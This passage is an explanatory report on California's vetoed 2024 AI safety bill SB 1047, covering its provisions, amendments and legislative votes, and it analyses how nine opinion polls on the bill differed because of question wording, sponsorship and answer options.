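# Polls, AI company employees and the veto of California's SB 1047

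## What SB 1047 required and how it reached the governor

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies building the largest and most expensive AI models to test for catastrophic risks and adopt written safeguards. The state's Attorney General could have held them accountable if they failed to take reasonable care. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in late August. Most polls found that voters supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

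The bill's author was State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. In Sacramento a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that promote it and often help to draft it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research non-profit, Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and the power of large companies, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group that works on AI. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office on the day of the Assembly vote, named all three. The Action Fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, was already citing public support before the bill left the legislature, saying in the same release that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill".

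### Which models and which harms

The reach of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), depended on its definition of a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Developers were to estimate the cost themselves, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

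Similar rules applied to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the operation thresholds each year by regulation. The agency could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation.

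The harms that developers had to guard against were large ones, under the heading of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
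- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from other software to which the model had not materially contributed. The bill was not about deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs, which take up much of the public argument about AI.

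### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications by other people, and describe the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

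Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

No state official had to approve a model in advance. Developers chose their own tests, and their first formal statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release. The shutdown requirement covered training and any models and copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

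Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2026, and publish a redacted report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Safety incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

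SB 1047 also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to train one. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

### Enforcement and whistleblowers

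The Attorney General could sue over any breach and ask a court for an injunction or damages. The heaviest civil penalties applied only where a breach had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies building similar models. None of these factors was conclusive.

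The bill included whistleblower protections for AI company employees like those who later wrote to Newsom. A developer could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act's safety rules. The same protection applied if they reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to fall under the bill's other rules and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who complained.

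The bill also called for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. A public consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support research and widen access to computing power, but only if the legislature funded that part of the bill.

### The amendments of August 2024

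An earlier version of the bill was stricter. On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which screens bills for their cost, passed it with five changes meant to make it "more palatable to Silicon Valley", as the Los Angeles Times (2024) put it.

The committee removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state regulator, and moved some of its functions to the existing Government Operations Agency. This reduced the state's role, but the final bill still included a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, whose job was to approve rules. In his veto message, Newsom described the Board as an entity that would "oversee the development of these models".

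The amendments also removed all criminal penalties from the bill. Earlier drafts had exposed developers to prosecution for perjury if they lied to the state about their compliance, but the amended bill replaced this with civil penalties.

The third change was to the legal standard. Developers had previously had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they had met their commitments. The new wording required "reasonable care", the negligence-law test of what a sensible person would have done in the same position. A company that had taken sensible precautions and still suffered a disaster would have been in a stronger legal position under this standard.

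Wiener also accepted the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which exempted small companies that adapt openly available models from the bill's duties. Finally, the amendments limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, though the Attorney General could still seek an injunction without either.

These changes affect how to read the polls, because some described the earlier text. The amended version went into print on 19 August, with a further revision on 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). A July poll question that mentioned a new regulator described a stricter bill than the one Newsom received. Safety testing, written protocols, a shutdown capability and suits by the Attorney General remained the core of the bill, so poll questions limited to those provisions did not go out of date.

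### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill already had the main elements of the later text by 2 April, the date of its first hearing for which a detailed analysis is public. These included what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called "a state entity to oversee the development of these models". On 6 May, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 to place the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*, 2024). The bill came off the list, and the full Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May.

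The Assembly was more divided when it voted on 28 August, and published counts of the result differ. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, and LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* both gave 41 to 9. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024) gave both 41 to 16 and 41 to 9 on the same page, while Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The best figure to use is the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which has 48 in favour, 16 against and 15 not voting.

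The most likely reason for the discrepancy is timing. Forty-one votes is a bare majority in the 80-member Assembly, which suggests that reporters recorded the count before all the votes were in. Members could also change their votes afterward, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for that day has several examples on other bills.

Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote again. It agreed to the changes on 29 August, by a reported 30 votes to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the bill had become milder.

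SB 1047 reached Newsom's office at 3 p.m. on 9 September. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted it among 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him that session. He had until 30 September to decide, and AP's *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* explained that he could sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. He vetoed it on 29 September with a message that criticised its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

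Overriding a veto in California takes the votes of two thirds of the members of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. A vetoed bill goes back first to the house where it began, and the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) listed SB 1047 with the note "Vote required: 27". The Senate had passed the bill with more than 27 votes both times it voted. The Assembly had passed it with 48 votes, six short of the 54 needed for an override. Some of the 15 members who had not voted might have made up the difference, and Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses. But an override would have required many of them to vote against a governor of their own party, and neither house held an override vote.

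## What each poll found

At least nine polls in 2024 asked voters about SB 1047, or about a proposal with the same core. Eight found majority support, ranging from 57 to 78 percent. The other, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Seven of the nine surveyed voters across California, one surveyed voters nationwide, and one surveyed only Latino voters in California.

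Nearly all of these polls came from organisations that had taken a side. Groups that backed the bill or wanted stricter AI rules ran or commissioned seven of the eight favourable polls, and the Chamber opposed the bill. The eighth favourable poll was a university poll, whose results came out the day after the veto.

### May to August

The earliest poll ran from 18 to 22 May, the week the Senate first passed the bill. According to David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), the firm chose 800 people from the voter file based on their voting history and checked that they were likely to vote in November. It reached them by mobile phone, by landline and through links in emails and text messages, in English and Spanish. The question, which did not name SB 1047, described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful new AI systems before release, add reasonable safeguards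 and answer to the Attorney General if they did not.

Of all respondents, 77 percent supported the proposal and 55 percent supported it strongly. Support rose to 82 percent after respondents heard more about the bill's core provisions. It was then 82 percent among both White and African American voters, 83 percent among Latino voters and 87 percent among Asian American and Pacific Islander voters. The memo does not give the share opposed. Sixty-six percent said they did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25 percent said they did, and 61 percent called AI safety rules a "very important" priority for California. All the provisions in the main question survived the August amendments.

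The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, very probably commissioned this poll, although this relies on one news report. The poll's memo names no client, and some later accounts credit only the polling firm while others name the Center for AI Safety. The American Prospect reported that the center's lobbying arm commissioned the poll, and KQED identified that arm as the Action Fund. No other group appears to have claimed to have commissioned it. Economic Security California Action's parent organisation, for example, publicised the Binder result in September alongside a poll of its own, and claimed to have commissioned only its own.

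The next poll came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for government oversight of AI. It ran four of the nine polls, more than anyone else. AIPI says in its releases that the field lacks an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it means to fill the gap. It wanted laws like SB 1047 and used polling to persuade lawmakers to pass them, though it did not sponsor the bill.

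On 9 July, AIPI polled 1,000 Californians drawn from panels of people who had signed up to take online surveys. The question summarised the bill and then gave arguments for and against it. Of those polled, 59 percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure, according to the full results in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, backed the bill. It published the poll on 23 July with a statement from its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, that a "disinformation effort" was under way against the legislation.

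AIPI also asked about eight parts of the bill separately:

| Part of the bill (July poll) | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity, testing and safety protocols for high-risk models | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% |
| Tests for whether large models can cause catastrophic harm | 67% | 11% | 22% |
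| Checks by cloud computing companies on who builds models | 59% | 11% | 31% |
| A public cloud computing platform | 54% | 11% | 35% |
| A new Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% |

Safety duties for companies were the most popular parts of the bill, and new public bodies and services were the least popular. The AI Policy Institute's release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, put support for the tests at 73 percent, six points above the full results, but the error makes little difference to the overall picture. The release also highlighted a subsample of tech workers, who were about as favourable as everyone else.

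AIPI polled 1,000 California voters online again on 4 and 5 August and found that 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Much of the survey covered changes to the bill proposed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reported that 55 percent wanted the bill left as it was and 23 percent wanted it less strict. Respondents preferred safety standards that applied before any harm occurred to liability only afterwards, by 69 percent to 17 percent, and broad whistleblower protections to narrow ones by the same margin.

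The final bill went against majority opinion in this poll on at least two points. Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed it ten days later. Fifty-one percent opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols and 25 percent were in favour, but the final text allowed redactions. The poll asked about each point separately, so voters might still have accepted either change as part of a compromise.

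The only poll to find more opposition than support followed within days. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The question described SB 1047 as creating a state agency to control AI development and exposing small startups to large fines. Twenty-eight percent supported the bill, 46 percent opposed it and 26 percent were neutral. Twenty-one percent strongly opposed it and 11 percent strongly supported it.

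Rosenblatt's memo was addressed to "Interested Parties" and named no client, but the Prospect's reporting makes the Chamber's role clear. The Chamber, the state's main business lobby, promoted the poll in Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes, and its spokeswoman defended the wording when the magazine asked. The Chamber did not publish the full results at first, but added them later the same day.

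The memo also contains findings that were friendlier to AI in general. Thirty-three percent of respondents viewed AI positively and 26 percent negatively, and 80 percent thought it at least somewhat important for California to lead the industry. Eighty-seven percent had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently, but none of the published questions asked how much they had heard about SB 1047.

AIPI's third poll appeared in late August, after the legislature had amended the bill. The American Prospect reported on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, that 70 percent of respondents supported the bill. The poll's first question opened with the same description of the bill as the July question. The magazine did not give the poll's dates, sample, margin of error or share opposed, so the result is harder to assess than those of AIPI's other polls.

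### September

In September the Latino Community Foundation (2024), a non-profit that funds community groups working to increase Latino voter turnout, published a poll of Latino voters in California. The research firm BSP Research interviewed 902 people online and by phone, in English or Spanish, and two charitable foundations paid for the poll. In its summary, the Latino Community Foundation reported "broad support for AI regulations" but gave no figure for SB 1047. The figure of 75 percent support for the bill comes from *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release by Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors.

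The Latino Community Foundation also took a side on the bill. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the sponsors' statement on the veto, which listed the foundation among the bill's supporters. The statement also included "77% of California voters" in the coalition, a figure from Binder's May poll.

Economic Security Project Action's release was mainly about a national poll it had commissioned from the online polling company YouGov, which questioned 1,136 registered voters from 11 to 13 September. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows that the question began by saying that the California legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects, then repeated Binder's description of the proposal almost word for word. Seventy-eight percent supported the proposal, 12 percent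 opposed it and 10 percent were not sure.

YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option. Eighty percent chose signing and 20 percent chose rejection. The favourable share was two points higher than on the previous question and the unfavourable share eight points higher, so it seems that most people without a view chose rejection when forced to pick. Only the respondents who lived in California were Newsom's constituents, so the result is better evidence of how the bill might have looked to a national audience than of opinion in the state.

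The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) designed its last poll to answer critics who thought its earlier ones were biased. Colson wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through web panels on 13 and 14 September, according to its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The main question described the final bill, including the new state board, and gave the case for each side. Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

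Support was lower on the poll's other questions about the two sides. When the question included more of the opponents' arguments, such as the claim that long-term risks were a matter for the federal government, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When it named prominent people and groups on each side, 48 percent sided with supporters, 33 percent with opponents and 19 percent were unsure. Asked which worried them more, 54 percent chose misuse of AI by bad actors and 31 percent chose the concentration of power in large technology companies, a concern that Ball and other defenders of openly available models had raised against the bill.

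The university poll ran from 12 to 25 September, longer than any of the others. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), California State University, Long Beach, and Cal Poly Pomona asked 1,685 likely voters about the November elections and several policy issues. USC's *State poll* (2024) described SB 1047 as a bill that would require developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures. It reported 56.9 percent in support and 14.7 percent opposed, leaving 28.4 percent who took neither side.

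A research centre at Cal State Long Beach with no stake in the bill sponsored the survey, so the poll is the best check on the others. It found the lowest support of any favourable poll, and low opposition. Its results became public only on 30 September, so they played no part in the public argument before Newsom's decision.

### The polls side by side

The table lists the polls by fieldwork date, except the Latino Community Foundation's, which is listed by month of publication. A dash means the figure is not in the published summary or report.

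| Poll | Who commissioned or ran it, and position on the bill | Fieldwork in 2024 | Sample and mode | Margin of error | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (probable), a sponsor | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters; phone and online | ±3.5 | 77% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute | Itself; in favour | 9 July | 1,000 Californians; web panels | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
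| AI Policy Institute | Itself; in favour | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters; online | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Bold Decision | California Chamber of Commerce; opposed | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters; online | ±3.09 | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute, in The American Prospect | Itself; in favour | August, reported on the 28th | – | – | 70% | – | – |
| BSP Research | Latino Community Foundation; in favour | Published in September | 902 Latino voters; phone and online | ±3.3 | 75% | – | – |
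| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide; online | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | The institute, in favour; Ball, opposed | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters; web panels | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| USC, Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona | University centre; no stake | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters; – | ±2.4 | 56.9% | 14.7% | 28.4% |

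The pollsters did not all calculate the margin of error in the same way, so the column is not a reliable ranking of the polls' precision. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95 percent confidence is at most 98/√*n* percentage points. That formula gives the margins the pollsters stated for Binder's 800 respondents (3.5 points), Bold Decision's 1,005 (3.09) and the university poll's 1,685 (2.4).

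However, pollsters usually weight their results, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as education and race. Weighting makes a poll less precise. The loss is often expressed as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. YouGov's published figures give an effective sample of about 1,000 from its 1,136 interviews. AIPI's margins of error imply about 355 in July, 400 in early August and 780 in September.

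The university researchers also weighted their sample, so their true margin must have been wider than the 2.4 points they gave. AIPI's July poll looks like the least precise in the table partly because its margin allowed for weighting. Even so, a lead of 39 points was far too large to be due to sampling chance. Margins of error cover only that kind of chance, not the effects of question wording or of who agrees to take surveys.

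Support for the bill rose across AIPI's first three polls, from 59 to 65 to 70 percent, but fell to 62 percent in its September poll, which used wording that an opponent had helped to write. The six-point rise between the first two polls could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. The full 11-point rise is probably too large for chance alone. Supporters sometimes said that the bill's popularity was growing, and in October an opinion piece in The Guardian counted six favourable statewide polls and said that support "rose over time".

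The early rise in support came partly from a drop in the undecided share, from 22 percent in July to about 10 percent in early August. Opposition also rose over that period. Among respondents who took a side, support barely moved, from 75 percent in July to 72 percent in early August and 71 percent in September. The university poll had a lower headline figure than these three AIPI polls but higher support among those who took a side, at 79 percent.

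The Guardian piece also said that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all the favourable surveys it cited. That description fits seven of the eight favourable polls in the table, but not the university poll.

### Support by party

Four of the polls have published results by party. Binder reported only the share in support, and the early August and September polls are also easiest to compare by that share.

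| Share in support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Future of Life Institute, AIPI results for July | 71% | 51% | 44% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 72% | 62% | 57% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 68% | 58% | 53% |

Democrats supported the bill more than any other group in every poll. A majority of Republicans supported it in three of the four polls, and in July they favoured it by 44% to 33%. AIPI's July release gave the figures for Democrats and independents but left out the Republican figure, which was the least favourable to the bill.

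The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranged from 9 points in Binder's poll to 27 points in AIPI's July poll, and was 15 points in both later AIPI polls. Republicans may have been so favourable in Binder's May poll because its question included no arguments against the bill, though the two firms also recruited their respondents differently.

Changes within one party from poll to poll are mostly too small to interpret. If Republicans made up a quarter of AIPI's July sample, for example, their effective sample size was about 90 and their margin of error about 10 points. The apparent rise in Republican support from 44 to 57 percent within a month could be chance. The finding that the bill had more supporters than opponents in each party is much firmer because it recurred in every AIPI poll that published results for both parties.

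Party differences nearly disappeared on one September poll question that named people on each side of the bill. Fifty percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 47 percent of Republicans agreed more with the supporters. The question listed Elon Musk as a supporter and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as an opponent, so Democrats and Republicans both saw familiar allies on the side their party was less likely to favour.

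Bold Decision, YouGov and the university researchers did not publish results by party for their questions on SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action called the national result "bipartisan" in its release. The large majority makes that plausible, but the published results do not show it.

### What voters wanted Sacramento to do

In its July poll, AIPI asked people whether they liked SB 1047 and what politicians should do about it. The questions about politicians came near the end, after those on the bill's separate parts. Forty-seven percent said their state legislators should vote for the bill, 15 percent said they should vote against it, and 38 percent were not sure. If the bill passed, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign it, 14 percent wanted a veto, and 34 percent were not sure.

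These figures are lower than the 59 percent who supported the bill in the same survey. On the question about the legislators' vote, 38 percent were not sure, up from 22 percent on the bill itself, while opposition fell from 20 to 15 percent. Evidently, some people who supported the bill when they read a summary of it were less certain that they wanted their representative to act on it.

Independents were the most likely to be unsure, at 48 percent on the legislators' vote and 47 percent on the governor's decision. Democrats favored Newsom signing the bill by 66 percent to 7. Republicans did too, but only by 38 to 28, with 33 percent unsure.

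In the July poll, 52 percent of Californians wanted Newsom to sign the bill, compared with 80 percent of respondents in YouGov's national poll. Much of the gap probably exists because YouGov's question had no "not sure" option. Among July respondents who chose between signing and a veto, 79 percent wanted him to sign. The two polls covered different populations and described the bill differently, so the close match between 79 and 80 percent may be partly a coincidence. A third of Californians in the July poll had no view on what the governor should do, which the 80 percent figure does not show.

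In the July poll, 60 percent of respondents called the bill "just right", 25 percent "not aggressive enough" and 14 percent "too aggressive". AIPI also asked whether a state representative's support for the bill would affect their votes, and 47 percent said it would make no difference.

The polls disagreed about whether California should be regulating AI at all, and the answer depended on the alternative on offer:

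- In AIPI's July poll, 57 percent said that California should lead on regulating AI, and 16 percent said that it should avoid harsh regulations that might drive companies away.
- In Bold Decision's August poll, 51 percent said that the federal government was best placed to make AI policy, and 25 percent chose the state.
- In the September poll that AIPI wrote with Ball, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent thought that only the federal government should regulate AI.

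These answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want California to act when there is none. Newsom had to decide when there was no federal law, so the September question is the closest to his actual choice. Fewer than half of respondents clearly backed state action.

### After the veto

No poll taken after the veto appears to have asked Californians about SB 1047 itself, so there is no direct evidence of whether they noticed or approved of Newsom's decision. Later surveys measured attitudes to AI in general. In December 2024, Myscofski (2024) of the public broadcaster CapRadio quoted Wiener's argument that public scepticism about AI should prompt lawmakers to regulate it before "something big happens that is really harmful".

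The MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI* described a survey of 1,400 Californians for the advocacy group TechEquity, in which 70 percent said they wanted strong laws to make AI fair. Fifty-nine percent worried that AI would benefit only wealthy corporations and not working people and the middle class. Carnegie California (2025) also ran a statewide survey on AI, which included questions about how residents saw the technology in relation to their work. These surveys suggest that general demand for regulation continued after the bill was vetoed. They cannot show how many people would have wanted SB 1047 in particular, because some who support "strong laws" may want rules on jobs, privacy or discrimination and have no view on catastrophic risk.

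## Why the results ran from 28 to 77 percent

Most of the difference between the polls comes from how the questions were worded. Binder polled Californians in May and YouGov polled Americans nationally in September. They used nearly identical descriptions of the bill and found 77 and 78 percent support. AIPI and Bold Decision described the bill very differently from each other when they polled Californians in early August. AIPI found 65 percent support, while Bold Decision, whose poll the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found 28 percent. The two polls were taken within days of each other, and the legislature did not amend the bill in between.

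### What respondents read

David Binder Research told voters that companies would have to test their most powerful new systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests revealed a danger such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons". Respondents read nothing about costs, objections or the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that was already in the bill when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in the spring. YouGov's 78 percent has the same weakness.

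The university researchers described the bill briefly. As USC summarised it, the bill would make developers of advanced models "adopt safety measures", with no list of disasters and no argument from either side. Support was 21 points lower than in YouGov's poll, but opposition was only about 3 points higher. Nearly all the difference was in the share of people who took no side, which was 28 percent in the university poll and 10 percent in YouGov's. Vivid examples of catastrophe may have moved people from having no view to being in favour, but the two polls also surveyed different populations, so this is only a plausible explanation.

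AIPI gave respondents the arguments for and against the bill. In July they read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected the bill to cause "red tape", drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. They also read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". This made the supporters' case more attractive, because they appeared to be worried about weapons while opponents appeared to be partly engaged in name-calling.

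Bold Decision gave respondents only the opponents' case. The question before the one on SB 1047 cited an estimate that AI could bring "up to 11 million new jobs" to California within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so the estimate implied growth of more than half. Respondents then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that "some say" such rules would drive investment and jobs away. The description did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm.

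### How the descriptions compare with the bill

The Chamber's poll question correctly described the bill as creating a new state body. The version amended on 3 July, which was current on all four days of interviewing, still included the Frontier Model Division. A committee vote removed the division three days after interviewing ended, but the Chamber was still promoting the poll result in late August.

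The rest of the description is harder to defend. The division would have reviewed developers' annual compliance reports, published summaries of them and updated the computing thresholds. Each developer would have written its own safety protocol, so the division would not have decided how companies built their models. A developer would have risked a fine for breaking the act, not for disobeying "orders from state bureaucrats", and the Attorney General would have had to go to court to recover it.

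The claim about startups conflicts with the bill's threshold, which covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model. That figure also appeared in a California State Assembly committee analysis before the poll. The American Prospect reported that it was more than the estimated cost of any known model. A young company could spend that much, but few people would call it small.

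The July text could also cover a company that spent less than $100 million, if it fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It set no minimum cost for fine-tuning; the August amendments added a $10 million floor. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. The Chamber could therefore have pointed to a real gap in the July text, though the smallest company affected would still have been spending tens of millions on one training run. "Tens of millions" was a fair description of the possible fines for a covered model, at least on the scale in the final bill.

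The favourable polls also had errors. AIPI's July question mentioned liability for developers who failed to take precautions and whose models then caused catastrophic harm. At the time, the bill allowed civil penalties for violations even when no harm followed, so the question made it sound milder than it was. The August amendments limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, so the wording was more accurate when AIPI reused it late that month. Binder and YouGov referred to "California companies", but the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in the state.

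### Was it a push poll?

Wiener told the Prospect that the Chamber's question was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both had an interest in discrediting it. The magazine also quoted an unnamed Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill, who called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that only 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill.

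Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the passage on financial penalties. Her reply answers the complaint about the size of the fines, but not those about startups, state orders or the omission of the safety provisions, which were the purpose of the bill.

The Bold Decision poll asked a loaded question, but it was not a push poll. Pollsters' professional bodies reserve that term for campaign calls that pose as surveys, which typically reach very large numbers of people and collect no usable data. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, recorded their answers and reported full results for each published question. Its result is therefore evidence of how voters respond to the opponents' description alone, and fewer than half of those given that description opposed the bill.

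### How wording moves answers

Survey researchers have measured several of these effects by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. None of the published polls on SB 1047 used this method, so the size of each effect in those polls can only be inferred.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to whatever statement an interviewer offers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser give an example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60 percent of the people they asked agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57 percent of a comparable group agreed with the reverse statement. The main questions on SB 1047 reduced this problem by asking people whether they supported or opposed the bill, which presents both answers equally.

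The risk is greater in the Future of Life Institute's full results for AIPI's July poll, where respondents judged eight parts of the bill in a row with no arguments against any of them. People can start giving the same answer to every item in such a list. Support still varied from 53 to 74 percent across the eight parts, so respondents distinguished somewhat between them.

One-sided information has a more obvious effect. Binder's respondents became more favourable after hearing more about the bill's core provisions, and the published memo reports no test of the opponents' case. Bold Decision's respondents had the opposite experience.

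The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters into the country. About 37 percent said yes when the question came first, and 73 percent said yes when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Bold Decision's item on jobs and leadership probably had a similar effect, because it put the economic stakes at the front of respondents' minds before they reached SB 1047. Without a version of the survey that reversed the order, nobody can separate the effect of question order from that of the loaded description.

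The answer options matter too. Schuman and Presser found that an explicit "no opinion" option typically led about a fifth of respondents to choose it instead of giving a view, but usually left the balance among the rest much the same. Bold Decision offered "neutral" instead of "not sure", so its 26 percent may combine people with mixed feelings and people with none. Economic Security Project Action's headline used the 80 percent from YouGov's forced choice between signing and rejecting, rather than the 78 percent from the question that allowed for doubt.

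The smaller undecided share in the AI Policy Institute's August poll also seems to have affected its questions on separate parts of the bill. Support for safety measures, cybersecurity rules, shutdown capability and liability was 9 to 10 points higher on each item than in July. Such a uniform rise is more likely to have come from fewer people choosing "not sure" than from Californians becoming equally more supportive of four different rules in one month.

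Among respondents who took a side, 87 percent were in favour in YouGov's poll and 38 percent in Bold Decision's, each of which gave only one side's arguments. The results were closer together, at 71 to 79 percent, in the university poll and AIPI's, which gave both sides' arguments or neither's.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Most respondents had probably never thought about SB 1047 before a pollster described it. That raises the problem of non-attitudes, which the political scientist Philip Converse set out in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many changed sides between interviews in ways that real persuasion could not explain. He concluded that a minority held a stable opinion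 and that the rest answered more or less at random.

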